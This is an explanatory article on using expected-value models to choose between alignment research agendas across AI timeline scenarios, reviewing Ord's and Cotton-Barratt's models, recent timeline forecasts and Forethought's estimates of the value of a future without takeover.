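# Expected-value models for choosing alignment research across AI timeline and slowdown scenarios

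## What does it mean to weight research by scenario?

Expected-value models are a method for choosing between alignment research projects that take different lengths of time when nobody knows how much time remains. For example, a funder with money for one grant might receive two applications. One team wants to test and monitor current AI models, and its results would be useful within two years. The other wants to work on foundational theory, such as a mathematical account of what it is for a machine to have a goal, and expects to need ten years. If the AI systems that matter arrive in three years, the theory will be unfinished. If they arrive in fifteen, the first team's tests may apply only to models that nobody uses any more.

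Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend for them. Most of this literature focuses on AI takeover, in which AI systems with other goals gain control of the future at humanity's expense. Alignment research has a deadline because it has to be ready before transformative AI, meaning AI capable of takeover or of changing civilisation on a similar scale. A timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, ideally a probability distribution over dates. A slowdown is a deliberate delay of AI development by a company, a government or a treaty, and it moves the deadline later.

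### The formula

The value of a research agenda *a* is a sum over scenarios *s*:

**V(a) = Σₛ p(s) × payoff(a, s)**

An agenda is a line of work with its own methods and time to completion. The scenarios are mutually exclusive futures that differ in when AI arrives and whether a slowdown occurs. Together they cover everything the funder thinks possible, so their probabilities p(s) add up to one. The last term, the conditional payoff, is the good that a fixed amount of extra work on the agenda would do in a given scenario.

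Suppose the funder uses only two scenarios, with transformative AI arriving either within ten years ("early") or after that ("late"). The payoffs below are invented, and each is the number of hundredths of a percentage point by which one grant reduces the probability of AI takeover.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Work on current models | 4 | 1 |
| Foundational theory | 0 | 6 |

If the funder gives the early scenario 60%, work on current models is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, and theory is worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. At 50%, the figures are 2.5 and 3.0, so theory is worth more. A ten-point change reverses the decision, and serious forecasters differ by much more than that.

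The payoff has to be the marginal value of one more grant, given what everyone else will already have contributed. If two hundred people work on monitoring AI models and together would cut the risk of takeover by two percentage points, each contributes a hundredth of a point on average. The next person to join may add only a tenth of that, because the easiest problems are already solved, so a funder who used the average would overrate the grant tenfold. What other people contribute also varies with the scenario. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that if AI arrives late, governments and philanthropists will have had longer to notice the risk, which leaves less for any one funder to fix.

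The funder also has to estimate the payoff conditionally, by supposing that a scenario is true and asking what the work would do in that world, which may be quite unlike the present one. The same note describes three such worlds, which differ in when AI fully automates AI research and development. If that happens by the end of 2027, the developer is very likely one of today's leading American companies, and no binding international agreements are in place. By 2035, other companies or China may have overtaken them. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead. A method for monitoring today's language models, or a good relationship with one company's safety team, is presumably worth much more in the first world than in the third.

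Skipping this step can cause two errors. First, if the funder enters the same payoff for every scenario, the probabilities sum to one and drop out, so the timeline forecast has no effect on the ranking. Second, the funder may double count the forecast by lowering theory's payoff because AI will probably come soon, then multiplying that reduced payoff by a low probability of late AI.

Forethought uses "leverage" to mean expected impact within a scenario, leaving aside how likely the scenario is. It helps to reserve that term for actors and use "conditional payoff" for agendas. A funder's leverage in a world where AI arrives in 2035 depends on all the agendas it could fund then. A researcher inside an AI company may have far more leverage than the funder if AI arrives in 2027, and far less if it arrives in 2035. How much weight a scenario deserves in planning depends on its probability as well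 as the actor's leverage, so ten times the usual leverage at a 2% probability counts the same as the usual leverage at 20%.

### Planning for one date

Public argument about timelines is mostly about single years, and a funder who plans for a single year can ignore all but one column of the table. The philosopher Toby Ord explained why this is a mistake in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026. Ord's main example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting AI early, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of reaching the milestone by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

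Ord forecasts a different milestone, AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval is 3 to 100 years. The difference in definitions may explain part of the eight-year gap between the two medians.

Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but a plan that assumes it has a 65% chance of being wrong about the timing.

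A funder who plans only for a forecast's median date ignores the chance that AI arrives earlier or later. A ten-year theory programme that started in 2026 would finish in 2036, six years after Kokotajlo's median of 2030, so a funder planning for that date would value it at nothing. The formula keeps about a quarter of the programme's late payoff, because Kokotajlo's forecast puts 24% of the probability after January 2037. The same programme would finish two years before Ord's median of 2038, so a funder planning for that date would value it in full. Yet Ord gives a one-in-five chance of AI within five years and a one-in-two chance by 2038, so the chance that AI arrives before the theory is ready is between a fifth and a half.

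Readers also mistake the most likely year in a forecast for a prediction. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI. That November, they clarified in a note that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

Forecasters also revise their medians. The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, recorded its changes in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median went from 2027 in the summer of 2024 to 2028 by April 2025, to the end of 2029 by August and to 2030 by November. That is a shift of three years in well under two years, and it is longer than the shorter grant.

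### Forecasts in late 2026

After that, the forecasts moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It is an earlier and narrower milestone than either of the two in Ord's essay. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile date for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Halstead's were January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050, and Lifland's were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. The three roughly agree on how soon it could happen, but their 90th percentiles span about forty years.

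Their simplest method starts from an estimate of how much AI already speeds up programmers (Kokotajlo's median was a factor of 2) and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months until the speed-up reaches 20. The excess grows from 1 to 19 in about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic suggested a doubling time nearer 3.6 months, which would move the date to around the end of 2027. All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a funder who thinks a slowdown is possible would need to adjust them before using them as p(s).

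The largest revision came in November. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had raised the pace of progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's distributions had put the probability of a factor that high by November at under 4%.

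They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their simple extrapolations put it between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's March forecast was for almost the same milestone, and its 10th percentile was 2027.

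If those numbers are right, even a two-year grant made now would have at least a 35% chance of finishing after the deadline. "Within ten years" would be much too coarse a scenario, and the funder would have to split it into at least two, AI before 2028 and AI some years later.

The update calls for caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed METR's findings at first but then had second thoughts. One was that extra computing power may explain some of the acceleration. Anthropic has probably been giving its researchers more of it for experiments, and doubling it relative to trend would by itself speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. Another was that AI may speed up each researcher by much less than Anthropic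 staff reported in informal polls, where answers ran as high as 12 times. OpenAI asked its researchers how much computing power or how many colleagues they would give up to keep the latest models, and Tadepalli calculates that their answers imply a factor of about 1.3. That would produce an overall acceleration of 1.10 to 1.12, far below 1.7, though Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

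The most important objection for weighting research is about which milestone the evidence covers. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that this may come soon but doubt that AI will outperform experts at everything soon afterwards, because it would still need data from other fields. Tadepalli argues that the METR report has no bearing on that second step. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also separates the two questions but updates on both, strongly towards early automation of AI research and moderately towards runaway progress afterwards. A funder therefore has to decide what the deadline is before choosing a forecast. If alignment methods must be ready when AI takes over AI research, the November evidence counts in full. If they are needed only when AI outperforms experts at everything, it counts to the extent that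 the funder believes the second step would quickly follow the first.

Other forecasts are later. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, some time after mid-May 2026, the community's median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. But the recent record is a reason not to treat such figures as a safe middle estimate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of actual progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Eighteen months is a short test and provides little evidence about the far tail of a distribution, but the results suggest that the early scenarios have had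 too little weight.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. On this view, a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or has no fallback if AI takes longer.

### Three levels of formality

Few publications apply the formula to alignment research, and most are research notes and forum posts. Forethought calls its contribution a "rough research note" and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The publications vary widely in how much arithmetic they include.

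The least formal way to weight research by scenario is to list the considerations in words. For example, if AI comes early, few people will have had time to work on the problem, so each contributes more, while if it comes late, money, staff and understanding will have had years to grow. Much of Forethought's note takes this form. Such a list can correct a one-sided argument, but it doesn't show which considerations outweigh others.

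Multiplying rough guesses together does give an answer. Ord, writing for Forethought, considers whether to write a book that would take about five years to have its effect. If there is a 20% chance of transformative AI before then, the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had without a deadline. This figure doesn't account for safety work likely being more neglected now than later, which favours direct work today. Ord thinks this is sometimes the larger effect.

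The note on leverage contains a similar calculation. Forethought guesses that a future without AI takeover would be 30 to 50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if it does so by 2027. At the top of that range, someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would have more leverage in the 2027 world only if they could cut it by more than 1.5 points there. A reader who disagrees with Forethought's guess can substitute another and redo the multiplication.

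An optimised model takes more work to build. The modeller writes each payoff as a function of the money or people an agenda already has, usually with diminishing returns, so that each added unit achieves less than the last. The modeller then finds the division of a fixed total budget that has the highest expected value. This can answer questions that a back-of-envelope estimate cannot, such as what share of the budget should go to theory and how much to hold back for later years. The model also needs more inputs, including the rate at which returns diminish, which nobody has measured for most alignment agendas.

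## How can work for early AI be compared with work for late AI?

Nobody had measured how fast the returns to safety research diminish in 2015 either, so Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derived a rate from ignorance about how hard the problem is. He used it in a formula that compares safety work aimed at early AI with safety work aimed at late AI and is short enough to fill in by hand. This was partly a reply to Toby Ord, who had argued a year earlier for leaving most of the research until later.

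### Ord's case for waiting

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked when an hour of work against threats to humanity's survival does the most good. For AI, Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among respondents from the "Top 100" AI researchers. Most of the risk therefore seemed to lie 25 to 35 years away, and people who work that far ahead can't see a problem clearly, which Ord called nearsightedness. They may pick the wrong risk or the wrong way of tackling it, duplicate work mainstream researchers would have done anyway, or struggle with something that later tools will make easy. Ord thought nearsightedness could plausibly make specific research in 2014 worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

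Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Correcting a movement's course early reduces wasted effort, and people who train early can use their skills for longer. Recruitment compounds, and Ord thought one early hour of it could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Research with many steps that each depend on the last also has to start early, because extra people can't shorten it much. A ten-year theory programme fits this description well, but Ord was less sure of this consideration than of any other. Examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

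Ord recommended spending the next decade on recruiting, training and figuring out what to work on, and leaving most direct research to later decades. He thought some direct research was still worth doing early, mainly to find out whether the risk was credible and to win the academic standing that would attract more researchers.

This plan assumes that the 25 to 35 years will be available. The day after the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader considered the possibility that they might not be. Suppose AI could arrive in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research will happen after year 20. Someone who works on the problem now will have done a much larger share of the total research if AI arrives in 10 years than if it arrives in 50. Cotton-Barratt expressed this argument as an equation.

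### Two problems, soon and later

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) divided AI safety into the problem people face if roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years (the soon problem, S) and the one they face if it arrives in 20 to 70 years (the later problem, L). Cotton-Barratt left out longer timelines on the grounds that current work probably matters less in them.

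For S, it makes sense to research solutions directly, such as ways to give a machine human values, and to bet on assumptions about what kind of AI will arrive so that at least some cases have a solution. For L, it may be better to encourage people to pursue safety careers, which could take decades to produce results.

Let p be the probability of facing a problem and m the chance that one more unit of work solves it. The value of that unit, v, is p × m, so the comparison is:

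**v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × m(S)/m(L)**

This is the usual sum over scenarios, simplified so that each kind of work is useful in only one of them. Forecasters can estimate the probabilities, but m is hard to estimate because nobody knows how much work AI safety needs.

### Why one more unit is worth 1/r

In an earlier post about problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt assumed that a problem is solved once people have put in D units of work, and that less work achieves nothing. For many research problems, nobody knows D even to within a factor of ten. A rough test for this is that no range from X to 10X has more than a 30% chance of containing D.

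The simplest way to represent this ignorance is to give every factor of ten the same probability. Suppose D lies somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. That range covers four factors of ten, so each has a 25% chance of containing D. In general, if D lies between x and y, the chance that a total of r units is enough is:

**P(r) = ln(r/x) / ln(y/x)**

The chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, so each doubling of the total adds the same amount. The gain from one more unit of work is the slope of this curve, 1/(r × ln(y/x)). With the invented range above, the gains are as follows.

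| Total work (researcher-years) | Chance of success | Gain from one more researcher-year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 0.11 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.011 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 75% | 0.0011 percentage points |

If the total work on a problem is ten times larger, the next unit of work is worth a tenth as much. The total counts all work done before the deadline, including work by people who have not yet joined the field. An extra researcher-year today changes the outcome only if the total would otherwise fall just short of D, the amount of work the problem requires. This becomes less likely as the total grows.

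This is the familiar argument from neglectedness in mathematical form. People who compare charitable causes often score them on scale, tractability and neglectedness. In another post, Cotton-Barratt considered a single funder of a problem that has already absorbed z units, and showed that one more unit is worth roughly kB/z. Here B is the benefit of a solution (scale), k reflects how likely and how near a solution is (tractability), and 1/z represents neglectedness. When the question is about deadlines, future work also counts, so r replaces z.

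The remaining factor, ln(y/x), measures how many factors of ten the difficulty might span. It could differ between S and L, but not by much. If one problem's difficulty spans six factors of ten and the other's spans three, this factor is only twice as large for the first, so Cotton-Barratt dropped it from the simple version.

The threshold is a crude assumption for alignment because a monitoring method can reduce the risk without solving the whole problem. But much the same curve appears without it. Cotton-Barratt argued that in a field of many separate problems, each doubling of resources achieves about the same amount if the problems' difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude and are not strongly related to their benefits.

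Both derivations treat effort as a single quantity. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) separates the difficulty of a problem from the quality of the approaches to it, so a run of failures may mean that the problem is hard or only that the approach was bad. If alignment researchers have mostly pursued bad approaches, their past work is weak evidence of how much more work the problem will take.

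### The first model

Nearsightedness enters as a factor n, the relevance of work done now compared with work done when AI is close. With m equal to n/r, the comparison becomes:

**v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)**

The last ratio has L on top because a problem that will receive a lot of work gains less from each unit.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people estimated the probability ratio after a discussion, and their median was 0.22. If S and L are the only possibilities, that implies an 18% chance of AI within 20 years. Five people estimated each of the other ratios, without discussion. The median relevance ratio was 1.5 and the median resource ratio was 10, so the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total if AI did arrive late.

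**0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3**

Early AI was four or five times less likely than late AI, but each extra unit of work on it did fifteen times as much good if it came. Extra work on early AI was therefore about three times as valuable.

The relevance ratio compares how much of its value current work keeps on each problem, so it can be small even if nearsightedness cuts the value of research by more than nine-tenths, as Ord guesses it could. If current work on the later problem keeps 10% of its value and current work on the soon problem keeps 15%, the ratio is only 1.5.

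The answer depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged. In one simple simulation of a whole field, people worked in parallel on 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. Doubling total resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units reduced the value of the next unit by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns imply a factor of 2. If returns fell that slowly everywhere, ten times the resources would reduce the value of a unit by a factor of only about 3, and the result of 3.3 would shrink to about 1. With 200 problems, the same doubling reduced the value by a factor of 1.9, which is close to logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt suspected that the slower decline was an artefact of running out of problems, since real fields usually find new questions as they grow.

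### The second model

The first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt thought this assumption particularly questionable. The second model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that the total amount of work grows exponentially from whatever people have done so far.

Call the work done so far h, the growth rate g and the time until the deadline T. The final total is then r = h × e^(gT), and its logarithm is ln h + gT. One more unit today raises ln h by about 1/h, whatever T is. If a field has done 100 researcher-years of work, one more makes the total 1% larger now and 1% larger at every later date. A 1% increase adds the same amount to a logarithm whether the deadline is 5 years away or 50. So the amount of future work drops out, and only past work matters:

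**v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)**

Five people estimated the ratio of past work on the two problems, again without discussion. Their median estimate was that researchers had done three times as much on the later problem.

**0.22 × 3 = 0.66**

On this model, work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable.

The calculation also drops the relevance ratio, probably because recruits can move to whatever work turns out to matter. Ord had made the same point about general-purpose resources such as money and influence. Keeping the ratio's median of 1.5 would have given a result of 0.99, which is almost exactly a tie.

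### Why the two models err in opposite directions

The second model follows from the first if growth is entirely self-sustaining. One unit of work today then becomes r/h units by the deadline, and multiplying the first model's value per unit by this factor cancels r and leaves 1/h. With the median estimates, r is 10 times as large for the later problem and h is 3 times as large. Work on the later problem therefore multiplies about 3.3 times as much as work on the sooner one, which reverses the first model's answer.

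The first model leaves out this multiplication for both problems. Work for late AI would have had decades to multiply, so the model favours work for early AI too much. The second model assumes that growth never levels off before the deadline and that only earlier work drives it, which both favour work for late AI. Movements usually run out of people who are easy to recruit, and a government may start funding safety research after a scandal unrelated to earlier researchers' work.

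Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the models. That is reasonable if work today attracts more work, but work today can also displace other work. In the post on charitable causes, Cotton-Barratt noted that other funders may give less once somebody has taken the best opportunities, and that this might happen in the long term. Displacement would probably reduce the value of later work most, which could push the true ratio above 3.3 and outside the two models' range.

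We have little evidence of how strong the growth effect has been. In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts for the Effective Altruism Forum, revived Ord's essay and asked whether more of the past decade's effort should have gone to community growth and less to research. A few readers replied and some favoured growth, but they offered only impressions.

Cotton-Barratt concluded that work for early AI and work for late AI had similar value, in that neither was orders of magnitude better. An unusually good opportunity on one side would therefore often beat a typical one on the other. Cotton-Barratt also concluded that people working on late AI should aim mainly to attract others. The models were also weak evidence that the field was neglecting early AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the reason might be psychological, since somebody who spends twenty years preparing for an unlikely event will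 probably look foolish afterwards, even if the preparation was wise. These conclusions were all tentative, because individual estimates varied enough to reverse the answer.

### Averaging the ratios

The report also includes a warning about uncertain inputs. A funder should work out the expected value of soon work and the expected value of later work, and only then divide one by the other. Taking the average of the ratio gives a different and misleading answer. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities:

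| | Soon work | Later work | Soon ÷ later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility A | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Possibility B | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

Soon work and later work are equally good, since each has an expected value of 5.5. Averaging the ratios can make either one seem five times better, because the last column averages 5.05 and so does its inverse, later ÷ soon.

For the same reason, Cotton-Barratt wanted the expected value of 1/r rather than one divided by the expected value of r. Suppose r, the number of researcher-years the later problem will receive, is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000. One divided by the average, 5,050, is about 0.0002. The average of 1/100 and 1/10,000 is about 0.005, or 25 times as large, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the field stays small. The size of the field decades from now is harder to predict than its size next year, so a funder who uses average totals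 will usually undervalue work for late AI more than work for early AI.

### What has changed since 2015

Cotton-Barratt divided early AI from late AI at 2035. A two-year project and a ten-year project that both began in 2015 would have finished before then, so the cut-off doesn't separate the kinds of research that funders now have to choose between. A cut-off 20 years from today would have the same problem. Cotton-Barratt called the cut-off somewhat arbitrary and invited readers to change it, but changing it redefines S and L, which changes every term in both models. For example, a cut-off a few years away would probably raise the relevance ratio, because researchers can already study the likely predecessors of AI that arrives in 2028 but not those of AI that arrives in 2045.

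The probability ratio has changed most. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. If the cutoff between early and late AI is five years, p(S)/p(L) is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, which is almost the ratio that the Future of Humanity Institute researchers gave for 20 years. The milestones differ, but roughly the same odds now apply to a period a quarter as long. Ord's dates are also late by current standards. The AI Futures Project's 35 to 65% chance of AI better than top experts before 2028 would give a ratio between about 0.5 and 1.9 for a cutoff barely a year away.

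If the line stays at 20 years, Ord's median of 2038 puts the ratio above 1. With the other medians unchanged, the first model then favours soon work by more than 15 to 1 and the second by more than 3 to 1. The second model switches to favouring soon work once the ratio exceeds one-third.

But the other medians have to change, because the field is now so much larger. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), two institutes did almost all AI safety work in 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them. Spending reached $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that a single nonprofit, Redwood Research, now runs on a $36 million grant. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 others. A commenter remembered at most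 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015.

If work on both problems rises a hundredfold, the ratios r(L)/r(S) and h(L)/h(S) stay the same, and so does each model's answer, although a unit of work on either problem is worth far less than before. The ratios change when new people favour one problem, as they seem to have done. The 2025 count lists three active organisations under agent foundations, a branch of foundational theory, and together they employ eight people. Far more people work on making large language models safe and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. These labels are a rough guide, since some theorists appear under other headings and some work on current models would also help if AI came late.

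According to the same source, the number of technical staff is growing by 21% a year. At that rate the total work ever done doubles in less than four years, so h mostly reflects recent work, and h(L)/h(S) could now be well below its 2015 value of 3. If it has fallen to one-third, a probability ratio of 0.25 makes the second model's answer 0.08, or twelve to one in favour of later work. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a field can overcorrect. Ord now thinks that people working on AI risk already hedge strongly towards early AI and may even be betting on it, although it is hard to see everything they do. Cotton-Barratt suspected the reverse in 2015.

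The growth rate also provides a check on r(L)/r(S). At 21% a year, total work grows tenfold in about twelve years, so the median of 10 fits two scenarios whose deadlines are about twelve years apart.

That calculation counts only human researchers, as both models implicitly did. Forethought points out that once AI can do a particular job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, with no hiring costs. This affects r first. Forethought expects AI progress to be slower near the deadline if AI arrives late, which would leave more time to use controlled AI researchers. If so, r(L) rises by more than r(S), and direct work by humans today should shift further towards the soon problem. If AI researchers also get a lot done in the last months before an early deadline, r(S) rises too and the ratio may hardly change.

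The second model's central assumption, that later work grows out of earlier work, is also weaker if AI systems do the research. A researcher recruited today may recruit another, but the supply of AI labour depends on money and computing power, so adding 1% to the field's work now would no longer add 1% at the deadline. In addition, n falls for any research that AI could soon do more cheaply, as in the part of Ord's nearsightedness argument about later tools. It falls less for work that helps people decide which research to give to AI. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic concerns AI development in general, but it suggests that a model of safety research should already include AI labour in r.

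## What should count as the payoff?

Cotton-Barratt's models score a unit of work by its chance of solving the problem, and they treat a solution as equally valuable no matter when AI arrives. The funder choosing between monitoring and theory did the same by measuring each grant in hundredths of a percentage point of AI takeover risk. But a world that avoids AI takeover could still go badly if a dictator seized it or people permanently committed to bad values, and the chance of this may depend on when AI arrives.

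That funder put the probability of early AI at 60% and valued work on current models at 2.8 and theory at 2.4. If a future without takeover is worth *w* times as much when AI comes late, work on current models is worth 2.4 + 0.4*w* and theory is worth 2.4*w*. Theory is then the better choice once *w* exceeds 1.2, a difference of 20% in the value of the future. Forethought estimates larger differences than that in its note on leverage.

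### Two rectangles

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) approximates the expected value of the future as the chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value, multiplied by how good the future is if we do. The note on leverage applies the same idea to takeover. P is the probability of avoiding takeover, and K is the value of the future without takeover, on a scale from 0 (as bad as takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The expected value of the future is then P × K, the area of a rectangle P high and K wide.

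People can enlarge the rectangle by making it taller or wider. Reducing the risk of takeover adds a strip along the top, which is as wide as the original rectangle. Improving the future that follows, for example by preventing a coup by people who control powerful AI, adds a strip down the side, which is as tall as the original rectangle. Forethought calls the areas of these strips takeover impact and trajectory impact:

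**Takeover impact = increase in P × K**

**Trajectory impact = P × increase in K**

If P is 80% and K is 0.25, raising P by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. Raising K by 0.01 adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, about three times as much, although it may be much harder.

The usual argument for concentrating on early AI is that takeover is more likely then and fewer people will have worked on preventing it, so each person can reduce the risk by more. This argument concerns only the height of the top strip. If K is much lower when AI comes early, the strip is also narrower, and its area may be smaller.

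### The value of a future without takeover

Forethought estimated K for three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The calculation assumes that almost all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that reaching one requires four things to go right over the next century or so. The probability of each assumes that people have avoided takeover and that the things listed before it have gone right, so K is the product of the four probabilities. Mia and Will, who wrote the note, give separate estimates in its table.

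| | Mia 2027 | Mia 2035 | Mia 2045 | Will 2027 | Will 2035 | Will 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **K, as printed** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
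| **K, recomputed** | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Mia shows the calculation only for this factor. It starts from the chance that a country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead too large for rivals to resist. For the United States, that chance falls from 85% in the 2027 scenario to 55% in 2035 and 35% in 2045. For China, it rises from 10% to 30% and then 50%. Mia puts the chance of extreme concentration at about 50% if China dominates. If the United States dominates, it is 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045, because slower progress gives people more time to prevent a coup. The total risk for 2027 is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, so the chance of avoiding extreme concentration is the 76% in the table. The same calculation gives roughly 80% for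 2035 and 73% for 2045, close to the printed figures. The chance is highest in 2035 because the danger of an American coup has fallen by then and a Chinese lead is still less likely than in 2045.

The other catastrophes are mainly great-power wars and engineered pandemics. A later date means more years in which one could happen before advanced AI can help prevent it, but also more time for defences and treaties. Both authors think the risk rises slightly overall, but this barely affects the result.

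"Good enough values" means that enough of the people in power start with values that would lead them, after careful reflection, to something close to the best future. Mia worries that people will lock in hastily chosen values if AI comes early. Will's estimates are much lower, partly because he gives some weight to the idea that only people already sympathetic to broadly utilitarian views would qualify. Both also consider how many people hold power. A world run by 100 people passes the test for extreme concentration, but a group that small is less likely to include someone with good values.

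The last factor is that people with good starting values could still fail, either because they suppress important ideas or adopt corrupting ones, or because they can't bargain with people who hold other values. Mia thinks an open society is most likely in the 2035 scenario and fears AI-driven changes in people's values most in 2045. Will also expects openness to help, but thinks competition between ideas could become so dangerous that state control of information would protect people, which would favour worlds led by China. Mia adds an argument that favours early AI. The estimate assumes that society has already avoided takeover, dictatorship and catastrophe, and avoiding them in 2027 would be better evidence of its competence than avoiding them with more time.

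A fifth factor covers everything else that might prevent a near-best future. The authors had no strong opinion on how it varies with the date, so they set it to 1 throughout.

### How much more must work on early AI achieve?

Forethought's range of 30 to 50% comes from the rounded products it printed. A future without takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario on Mia's estimates, and 54% more on Will's. Work aimed at 2027 therefore has to cut takeover risk by that much more to do as much good. Using the unrounded products, the thresholds are 31% and 56%.

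The discrepancy is larger in the comparison with 2045. Mia's four factors for that year multiply to 0.157, but the table gives 0.14. Correcting this lowers her ratio of the 2035 future's value to the 2045 future's from 1.93 to 1.75. Recomputing Will's ratio raises it slightly, from 1.58 to 1.62. Work aimed at 2045 would therefore have to reduce takeover risk by 62 to 75% more than work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable, rather than the 58 to 93% more that Forethought states. The order of the three scenarios stays the same, though on Will's estimates 2027 and 2045 are only 4% apart.

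Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main reason the future is worth less if AI comes early, but that factor plays a fairly small role in the table. Nearly all of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from values and reflection, although less extreme concentrations of power do affect the estimate for values. If 2035 had the same numbers as 2027 for these two factors, its advantage would shrink to about 4% on Mia's estimates and 6% on Will's. Mia calls her numbers for both factors "illegible guesses", and Will is particularly unsure about reflection.

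The authors don't put much trust in the order either. They first thought that later AI probably meant a better future, because the early scenarios seemed so chaotic, but they changed their minds, partly because they considered China's prospects. They write that a slightly different model, or estimates made on a different day, could easily put 2027 first. They consider the conceptual point that K belongs in the calculation most important.

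Mia's K for 2035 is four times Will's, mostly because they differ on values. The difference in K matters little for choosing between dates, since each author's general optimism or pessimism cancels out of the ratios, but it matters a lot for choosing between takeover work and trajectory work. If P is 80%, raising K by 0.01 does about three times as much good as raising P by one percentage point on Mia's estimates, and about twelve times as much on Will's.

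### Which date should each actor plan for?

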